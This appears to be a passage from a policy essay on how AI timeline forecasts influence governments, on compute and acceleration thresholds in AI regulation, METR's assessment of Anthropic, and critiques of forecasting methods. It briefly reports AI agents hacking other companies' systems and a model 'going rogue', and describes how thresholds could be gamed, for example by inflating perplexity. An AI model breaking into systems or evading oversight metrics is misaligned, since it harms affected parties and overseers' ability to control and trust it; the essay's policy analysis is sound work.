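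Douthat then asked whether the US government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. "I don't know," Vance said, citing the arms race with China. If the United States paused and China did not, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

This exchange is good evidence that Vance read the scenario, but not evidence of anything higher on the scale. He did not mention any of its dates or probabilities, or say that it had changed his mind.

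People who follow AI policy have drawn opposite lessons from the vice president's answer. One critic argued that *AI 2027* had failed completely if it was meant to make the White House take a pause seriously. Much of the story is about an arms race with a Chinese company, and only American AI has a chance of being aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals people intend. A reader could therefore conclude that making AI safe and beating China are the same task. A defender replied that Washington had seen new technologies as a contest with China for over a decade, and that getting a vice president to discuss a pause without dismissing it was a remarkable result for one piece of writing.

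The defender is probably right that the scenario did not create the race. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told a House committee in June 2025 that he had seen signs in 2018 of China's interest in AI. But Douthat, not Vance, brought up the pause, and nobody knows how Vance would have answered before he read *AI 2027*, so his answer is weak evidence for either side. A forecast that superintelligence is two years away can also support either policy, since it gives officials a reason to hurry if they mainly fear China and to slow down if they mainly fear losing control of AI.

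The AI Futures Project had said that *AI 2027* was a prediction and not a recommendation. In July 2026 it published a recommendation, *AI 2040*. According to Axios, the proposal is to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox describe its central element as a verified agreement between the United States and China to ban runaway "intelligence explosions", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Because 2040 is a target, a briefing that listed it beside the group's forecasts would make it look as if the group had moved its timeline back by more than a decade.

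*FP! Week In Review #41*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, compared the plan in *AI 2040* to the early 2023 calls for a pause and called its premise absurd, though the objection was not mainly to the technology. Kokotajlo himself told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even if "your audience is probably not going to listen". There is no sign yet that *AI 2040* has reached the first level with a named official.

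Forecasting may influence officials in a way that public statements don't show. On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo urged people to work through in detail what would happen if they followed their plan for the future, or if they tried to muddle through without one. An official who dropped a bad plan after doing this would have no reason to announce it.

### Dates from company executives

Hearing transcripts make it easier to find where a forecast was cited than who read it. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) records a House hearing on AI and China held on 25 June 2025. Jack Clark of Anthropic testified that "powerful AI", which he likened to a country of geniuses in a data centre, "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". According to Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Clark also used this short timeline when asked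 about a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. He said that the country needed a federal framework, and that blocking state laws without one would leave a vacuum just as powerful AI arrived.

By the time Mowshowitz wrote about the hearing a week later, Congress had removed the moratorium from its budget bill. His account contains no evidence that Clark's timeline influenced the removal.

The other witnesses relied less on dates. Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist, called it "difficult, if not impossible" to predict how the competition over AI would develop. Beall said nobody knew when AGI might arrive, but described a "San Francisco consensus" that it would arrive before anyone was ready. He asked Congress for a classified programme to test the risks of losing control of AI and of its use as a weapon. These tests would be useful whether AGI was two years away or ten.

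At the same hearing, the senior Democrat on the committee, Raja Krishnamoorthi, said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to obey the law and be aligned with human values. This was the closest the hearing came to the agenda level. The bill presupposes that AGI may come, but Krishnamoorthi gave no date or probability for it. He showed a clip he said was from *The Matrix* and cited a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI. He announced the bill before the witnesses spoke, so the date Clark gave at the hearing cannot have prompted it.

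CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also cited forecast dates in its *Testimony before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, which argued that the government has a critical interest both in protecting leading AI companies' trade secrets and in monitoring the technology they build. The testimony quoted three chief executives. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was most likely to come in 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during the current presidential term, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it was probably three to five years away.

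Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, told a budget conference in May 2025 that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and that the Commission now expected this "already next year" (The National, 2025). She used the new date to argue for a more responsive budget. According to a longer quotation in the Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026*, she said nobody could determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget cycle, so the next budget would "need to respond fast".

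The speech belongs at the cited level, because nothing in it shows that the Commission would have proposed a more rigid budget if it had still expected human-like reasoning in 2050. Von der Leyen argued that the budget should be flexible because technology is unpredictable, and a wide range of dates would have supported that argument too, perhaps more convincingly.

The source of her date is unusually clear. In November 2025 more than 70 scientists asked her to retract the statement, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. They wrote in their letter, part of which appears in peberanek's *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), that the Commission had disclosed its sources after a lengthy process and had relied on statements by Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. The scientists called these statements marketing.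 They had good reason to object to the sources, because all three men profit if governments and investors expect rapid progress. The men's financial interest does not show the date was wrong, and "approach human reasoning" is too vague for anyone to check.

*AI hype is steering EU policy off course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) argues that speculation about AI progress has gone beyond speeches. It points to the AI Continent plan, in which the European Commission expects the next generation of leading AI models to bring a leap in capabilities. If so, an official strategy contains a forecast, though it is a general expectation of progress with no timeline.

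The dates in the House hearing, the CSET testimony and the Commission's disclosure came from people who run or represent AI companies. None of the quoted statements included a probability for each year, which the AI Futures Project and the expert surveys provide. Clark said "could be", Altman said "probably" and Amodei said "most likely". An official who hears all three may remember only that AGI is coming soon.

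### Forecasts in an official report

The International AI Safety Report is a more careful route for forecasts to reach governments. World leaders asked for it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. For the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues added scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes.

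Bengio and colleagues' opening list of developments includes a trend in the same form as METR's time horizon. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. This more than threefold increase implies a doubling time of less than eight months. Bengio and colleagues also warned that AI still failed at some apparently simple tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture, and they described three plausible paths to 2030. Progress could slow or stop, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. Their summary gives no probability for any of the three.

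The half-hour figure was soon out of date. If "reliably" means about 80% success, METR's May result for the Mythos preview was already about six times as long.

The report cites forecasts and has forewords by ministers from Britain and India. It is not evidence that those forecasts put AI on the agenda, because governments commissioned the series in 2023, before it included the new forecasts. The report does not recommend policies, so evidence of its effect on decisions would have to come from what governments did with it.

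### What 111 security practitioners expected

Many American security officials expect AGI soon. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, surveyed 111 practitioners and policymakers between 30 April and 15 July 2026, and Mauro (2026) reports the main findings in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. The respondents included retired generals, former under secretaries and people still serving in government, and 93% had worked on AI policy. Most expected "AGI-like" systems within a few years and superintelligence soon after. More than half thought the risk of a catastrophic loss of human control over AI was at or above the level they considered acceptable.

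The survey cannot show that forecasts caused these beliefs, because it recorded what people thought at only one time. To establish a cause, researchers would need to give a forecast to a random half of such a group, or at least compare the same people's answers before and after they read one. People who work on AI policy also use AI products, attend briefings and talk to company staff, and any of these could have persuaded them. Officials who already expected AGI could instead have chosen to work on AI and then sought out forecasts that agreed with them.

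IST closed the survey just before an autonomous OpenAI agent broke into outside infrastructure, so respondents were not reacting to that incident. But it opened the survey right after Claude Mythos appeared, and an impressive new model may have influenced respondents more than any published timeline.

The practitioners also did not simply adopt the largest expert forecasts. That same spring, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a conditional median of 2050 for AGI, though its definition may be much stricter than "AGI-like". There was a similar gap on biological weapons. Seventy percent of the practitioners said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone will develop them. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said at the launch event that this was more agreement than she usually heard from people who build biological AI models or have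 laboratory experience.

### What led to the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence would be the most important case if a forecast had shaped it. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. The companies will also meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve.

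None of these terms contains a date for AGI, a probability of catastrophe or a time horizon, and the news reports on the signing do not mention a forecast. There is therefore no evidence that forecasts played a part in the Accord.

There is much better evidence that recent incidents prompted the Accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. The Accord's text fits this explanation closely, because the companies promise that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

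Politics may also explain the Accord. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said that slowing AI development would be good. Local opposition to data centres was also a problem for Republicans before the November elections. OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who signed the Accord, and his wife had given $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump. Public pressure could explain why there was an agreement, and the companies' influence why it was voluntary, though neither link is proven.

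Forecasts may still have mattered indirectly. The summit followed warnings from technology executives that the industry should slow down or risk losing control of AI, and those executives may have believed their own timelines. But the Accord does not slow AI development. Like *AI 2040*, it calls for outsiders to check the companies' work, though outside audits are a common way to supervise companies. It includes neither a delay nor a deal with China, the proposals that would point to *AI 2040* as a source.

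Critics of the industry see forecasts of disaster as a form of lobbying. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* reports that in a September 2023 speech, von der Leyen repeated the wording of an open letter from AI executives about existential risk and praised the industry's voluntary rules. It adds that some months later she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. This sequence is consistent with the argument that talk of distant dangers helped companies avoid rules on present ones, but it does not prove it, because governments also had economic reasons to want lighter rules.

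Forecasts can also influence how lawmakers respond to incidents. After OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. The act would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model takes risky actions that its developer did not intend. The incident was the immediate cause of the proposal, but Moran had already said at the June 2025 hearing that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development. That expectation may have made him readier to act when something went wrong, an influence that a search for forecasts in the bill's text would not reveal.

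Policymakers listen to forecasters more after incidents. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported plans for a briefing on 16 September 2026 at which Ajeya Cotra, the METR forecaster, would speak to senators alongside the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark. Sanders attributed the timing to the enormous attention AI had received in recent weeks. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee two weeks later, the day after the companies signed the Accord.

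## What happens when a measure becomes a threshold?

The White House Accord covers the six companies whose leaders signed it, so nobody needed a number to decide which companies it covers. Lawmakers who want a rule to cover future companies cannot list them, so they need a criterion that an official can check. For AI, they have mostly chosen a quantity and set a threshold for it.

A threshold turns an estimate into a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a rule applies once a company's rate of progress reaches twice its old rate, and the best measurement of that multiple has a standard error of 0.2. A company whose true multiple is 1.9 would be wrongly measured at 2 or more about 31% of the time, and a company at 2.1 would be wrongly measured below 2 equally often. For a company at 1.4, the measurement would wrongly reach 2 less than once in 700 tries. A rough measure can therefore support a rule if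 few cases fall near the threshold.

### Counting operations

Most AI laws set their thresholds in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Ten thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. Reaching 10²⁶ would take ten times as many chips or ten times as long.

| Law | Line | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
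| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10²⁵ operations | Regulators presume "systemic risk", and the company must test the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | The company must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and the largest must publish a safety framework |
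| New York's RAISE Act (signed in December 2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident |

Compute is attractive as a threshold mainly because a company can tell whether it will cross it before the model exists. The company plans a training run months ahead and pays for the chips, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until there is a model to test. Compute has also risen along with ability from one generation of models to the next. Because large runs are expensive, a compute threshold leaves out universities and most small firms without needing a special exemption.

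A training-compute threshold becomes a poorer guide to what a model can do as software improves. If the compute needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in 2026, well under the European threshold. Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses to answer, and reasoning models do better when they work on a problem for longer. Small specialised models can also fall below a general threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set a threshold of 10²⁶ for most models but 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. The two state laws have no such lower threshold.

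The EU law makes some allowance for these errors. A company whose model is above the 10²⁵ threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can also change the threshold. Starting by January 2027, California's technology department must advise each year on whether the state's definitions need updating.

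### Anthropic's line at a factor of two

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous AI abilities, includes a threshold based on the speed of AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions for meeting it. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research, not from compute or other inputs.

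The best outside evidence on both conditions is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that Anthropic could decline requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

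Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Part of the evidence was AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the larger structural uncertainty from the choice of models and method. METR's other analyses, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

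Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of notes on LessWrong, dprkay had an AI redraw METR's chart and found that the data also fit a sudden jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. METR argues against a jump alone, but dprkay's version also includes a lasting acceleration.

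Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one step up at Mythos and no other change of pace. That reading no longer holds once unreleased internal models are included. A regulator who followed only product launches would have missed the most useful part of the trend.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. In the filing for its share sale that same week, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The two could agree on every measurement and still disagree about this, because METR's baseline is a 19-month period and the policy's is the fastest sustained rate. If that fastest rate were 10% above METR's baseline, a rate twice METR's baseline would be only about 1.8 times the policy's. METR lists an unusually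 slow earlier period among the reasons its estimate might be too high. The published evidence shows that Anthropic is close to the threshold but not whether it has crossed it.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI multiplied that by about 1.7. The AI Futures Project used the 1.7 figure when it revised its dates in November. METR called the 80% substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

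METR was much more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A regulator watching for a surge in training compute would therefore have seen no sign of the acceleration.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responded to the assessment with another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared and AI agents were too weak to be much help with research. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. The doubling that METR measured might therefore come from the same change in training methods, reaching Anthropic a year later.

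METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. The disagreement is over why the faster pace has lasted. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, without much help from AI agents, so persistence alone is not evidence that AI is responsible. METR had other reasons for its view, but Cotra says Anthropic redacted them.

AI could also be doubling the pace of software progress alone, or of total progress, which includes gains from training compute. If software and training compute each supply half of progress, as Lifland assumed in 2025, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If software normally supplies two-thirds, it must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally for software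 progress, so its pace depends on the square root of labour. Making software progress two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to perhaps ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Cotra's estimate is close to the average answer in informal polls of Anthropic's staff, who said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence. A threshold of "a twofold speed-up from AI" could refer to any of these quantities, and Anthropic would be far past it on one but might not have reached it on another.

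### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had lowered its confidence in this assessment because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements.

METR saw a private version of the same report, and Brinsa describes how it differed from the public one. It gave Anthropic's central estimate as just below 2. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

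METR was right about this. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, while reasonable changes of method can move estimates of this kind by tens of per cent. "Below two" accurately described the central estimate, but nobody would have described 1.97 that way without a threshold at 2, and Anthropic had a reason to favour that wording. The same words would also have fit a figure of 1.3, and a reader would take them to mean that the company had measured its position and found some margin left before the threshold.

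METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This was the second time that year that METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but disputed its reasoning. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

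### The evidence behind the redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the November assessment, and METR states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where a redaction mattered and list the kinds of evidence affected, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but it could not disclose the contents.

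Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since someone who fears an AI race should not want to publish methods for faster research. Secrecy also protects the company's commercial lead. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, and METR has some potential conflicts of interest. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR disclosed this itself, and it criticised the redactions while acknowledging that doing so could cost it future access to companies.

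METR says much of what Anthropic withheld had several plausible interpretations, so even the full evidence might not have settled the matter. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the unredacted report. Legislators could then see the evidence behind the estimate without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors, but they would still have to interpret it.

### How the number reached the news

Chan and Huamani (2026) reported the assessment for the Associated Press on the day it appeared, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. They open by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". They later explain that the estimate covers well-specified tasks, that Anthropic made redactions and that METR's team disagreed internally. They also quote METR's finding that the public August report "overall understates the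 level of acceleration". The story omits the range from 1.3 to 3, so readers learn that the estimate is uncertain but not that the true figure might be only a 30% increase.

EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) put the benchmark figure in its headline and a warning about uncertainty directly beneath. The figure of 1.9 looks more exact than METR's overall judgement of "about twice", but it rests on less evidence, because the overall judgement also drew on other sources. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported in one sentence both the range from 1.1 to 2.9 and the drop to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, and Lorica still considered the central finding significant.

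### A limit on perplexity

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

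Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one word or word fragment at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next one. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the ones that actually came next. If those were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 (the cube root of their product, 1/64), so the perplexity is 4. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. If it had assigned 1/2 each time, the perplexity would be 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

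The measure has advantages as the basis for a rule. It needs no human marker, and it does not run out of hard questions as quickly as a benchmark. Research led by Jared Kaplan showed in 2020 that it also falls smoothly as training compute grows, so a company can predict it fairly well before a large training run.

Kaplan, now at Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model a much better programmer without making it better at predicting text, so a company at the limit could keep improving its product that way. Language models have also predicted text better than people for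 years, including models that could not do most people's jobs, so a comparison with humans on this measure is a poor guide to who is better at the work.

A company could easily game the figure by raising its model's perplexity. It could take the model that gives 1/2 to each correct word, halve all its probabilities, and spread the remaining half evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 words. Each correct word would then get just over 1/4, and the perplexity would rise from 2 to almost 4. The ranking of words would stay the same, so a user who always takes the model's first choice would notice no difference. An auditor with access to the model could detect and reverse this, but one who saw only the reported score could not.

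### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once an authority relies on it for control. The usual short version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This happens because people can then gain by changing the measure without changing what it stands for. Before the AI Act, a company had no reason to care whether training a model took slightly more or less than 10²⁵ operations. Now a company planning a training run of 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations can cut it by 6% and avoid the presumption of systemic risk, with almost no loss in the model's ability.

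Thresholds on ability also reverse the usual incentive. Companies normally want high scores, and critics worry that they train for the test. When a high score brings duties, a company benefits from a low one and may be able to get it without falsifying anything. The estimates here range from 1.1 to 2.9 and mostly fit the data equally well, so a company could stay below 2 by choosing its method. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, and it volunteered in its filing that it might soon cross the threshold. But a rule also has to work for less candid companies, so it should specify the method in advance and assign the measurement to someone with no stake in the result.

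A threshold rule should also specify whether a company must act when the confidence interval includes the threshold. If the threshold is 2, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would require the company to act under a rule based on the upper end of the interval, but not under one based on the lower end.

A threshold with these faults can still be better than none, depending on what happens when a company crosses it. If crossing it leads to more testing and a notice to regulators, as it mostly does under the compute laws, a false alarm wastes some staff time and regulators can designate a missed case later. The same threshold would be hard to defend as the basis for a ban. Officials who reject every imperfect measure would have to judge each company by impression, and companies could not know in advance what the law required of them.

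Vague promises are also harder to check. METR could object to the public statement "not yet by a factor of 2" because Anthropic had committed to a number and there was a private estimate of the same quantity to compare it with. If the policy had promised action when acceleration became "substantial", the company could have said in August that acceleration was not substantial, and METR would have had no figure to dispute the claim.

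## When is a quantified claim about AI scientism?

Anthropic's rate of progress is hard to measure, but nobody doubts that there is something to measure. Critics of AI forecasting make the more basic charge that some forecasts contain no knowledge of the future, and that the equations and graphs only make a guess look like a measurement. This is scientism, the use of the forms of natural science where they do not yield the knowledge they appear to. Economists, historians and philosophers developed the charge long before anyone applied it to AI, and each version predicts a somewhat different fault.

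### Older warnings about numbers

Prices and wages depend on facts scattered among millions of people, which no statistician can collect. In *The Pretence of Knowledge*, his 1974 Nobel lecture, Friedrich Hayek argued that his fellow economists had therefore built theories on the few quantities they could measure and treated the rest as unimportant. He did not object to mathematics, and he thought economists could predict general patterns, though not exact figures. If AI is a similar case, forecasters will rely too much on computing power, which is easy to graph, and account poorly for the growth of ideas.

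The economist Charles Manski wrote in 2011 about "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions that depend on assumptions too strong to believe. One of his examples was the official estimate, given without a range, that the 2010 US health reform would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Weaker assumptions give less precise answers that more people can accept. By this argument, a forecaster who names one year for AGI should widen it to a range of decades after dropping the assumptions that nobody can check.

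In a 2015 article on growth theory, Paul Romer criticized "mathiness", a loose connection between an author's words and symbols that lets readers accept a verbal claim the mathematics does not support. In a forecast, mathiness would appear as gaps between the text and the code, and titotal found such gaps in the model behind *AI 2027*.

In 1990, Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed that a figure used in policy should come with its unit, its spread, an assessment of its reliability and a "pedigree", which grades how somebody arrived at it. A number from repeated experiments gets a high grade, while the same number from an informed guess gets a low one. Andrea Saltelli and colleagues later proposed a similar audit for whole models, in which the auditor varies the inputs and also asks who built the model, for what purpose, and which assumptions went in without discussion. They would expect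 a large model of AI progress to depend on one or two inputs that hardly anyone had examined.

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter examined why officials turn to numbers. He compared the US Army Corps of Engineers, which had to defend its projects against railways, power companies and rival agencies, with French state engineers, whose standing was secure. The Americans developed strict rules for calculating costs and benefits, while the French could rely more on their own judgement. Porter's account predicts that the most elaborate AI forecasts will come from organisations that have to justify unusual decisions to sceptical outsiders. It explains the form of a forecast but doesn't establish whether the forecast is right.

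### From the brain to a date

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" is a good test of these arguments because it was careful and influential, and is now old enough for others to check some of its inputs. Cotra was working at the time for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. She asked when "transformative AI" would become affordable, and defined it as software that could make the world economy grow ten times as fast, at 20% to 30% a year.

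She started with the computation that a human brain performs and estimated what a neural network of similar ability would need. Her central figures were roughly 10¹⁶ operations per second and 10¹³ training examples. If the network takes one second per example, training takes about 10²⁹ operations. If it must run for three hours (about 10,000 seconds) before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded, training takes about 10³³ operations.

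Cotra also used other anchors, including the computation that all animals' nervous systems performed during evolution. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, she divided 90% of the weight among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

Cotra's remaining step was to estimate when a company could afford that much training. Training the largest model in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, had taken about 10²³ operations. Cotra projected how fast companies would increase their spending, how fast computation would get cheaper, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Multiplying the three gives the yearly growth in effective compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

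When Cotra posted the work for comment, as *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), she warned that the estimates were "very much in flux" and asked people not to share its main graphics on social media. One admiring reader nevertheless compared her framework to a climate model, and other ways of forecasting AI to extending a line through past temperatures.

### Yudkowsky's charge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought it worthless to forecast AGI from comparisons with biology. He argued this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an invented dialogue with earlier forecasters and Open Philanthropy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody would predict AGI for the year in which engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. That prediction would be absurd because brains and chips use energy so differently.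 Yudkowsky argued that they use computation just as differently, and that forecasters overlook this only because they know less about how brains and chips use computation.

Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on how much computing power is available, what researchers know, and how much computing power AGI requires given that knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph, which is close to Hayek's complaint. He thought combining several estimates would not help: "Doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways will not save you." He expected the report's length, many alternative calculations, and caveats to give readers more confidence in it. He also noted that 2050 was exactly 30 years away, which fits Platt's law, an old joke that forecasters always put AI 30 years in the future. He suspected that adjustable inputs had helped produce that answer.

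The comparison with watts is weaker than it looks, because by 2020 researchers had shown that language models improved predictably as training compute grew, and nobody had shown anything similar for power supply. But researchers could not tell from that finding how much compute matches a human brain, so the anchors still depended on analogy.

Whether a chain of guesses can be useful depends on how wrong each one is. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) considers multiplying five guesses, each wrong by a factor of about two in a random direction. Some of the errors cancel, so the product is typically wrong by a factor of 4.7 (2^√5). But a single guess that is wrong by a factor of a million ruins the answer. The essay takes Cotra's evolution anchor as a sign that she made errors that large, because nematode worms account for more than 90% of its computation and seem to have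 little bearing on how humans became intelligent.

### A bound or a best guess?

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky (2021), who then co-led Open Philanthropy, answered that Yudkowsky had attacked a claim Cotra never made. He read her result as a soft upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive. He reasoned that if brute-force training would be affordable by a certain year, somebody will probably have built transformative AI by then, either that way or by a cheaper route. On his blog, Cold Takes, he accepted that AI almost certainly would not arrive in the way the model assumes.

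Treating Cotra's date as an upper bound answers the complaint that she had ignored new methods, since a more efficient method would only make the date earlier. It does not answer Yudkowsky's doubt that brute-force training would work at all, a point on which Karnofsky said people could reasonably disagree. An upper bound should not be used as a median, but Cotra recommended treating hers as a rough central estimate because she thought other obstacles, such as a lack of data, might delay AI about as much as unknown methods would bring it forward. Her forecast for all routes to AI therefore depended on her judgement as well as the equations, which produced a date for only one route.

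Karnofsky also disputed Platt's law, which he thought fitted past forecasts poorly. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew several people who had used the same report to reach medians of 15 years or less. These differences are a fair reply to the suspicion that the method always yields 30 years, but they also mean that the report narrowed the range of reasonable dates much less than readers would expect from its length.

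### The input that failed

By 2026 researchers had better data on the trends. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, by Scott Alexander, reports John Crox's check of Cotra's figures and Tom Davidson's 2023 update. Cotra and Davidson had both forecast spending and chip prices fairly well, but they expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the real figure was about 3. Effective compute was therefore growing 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

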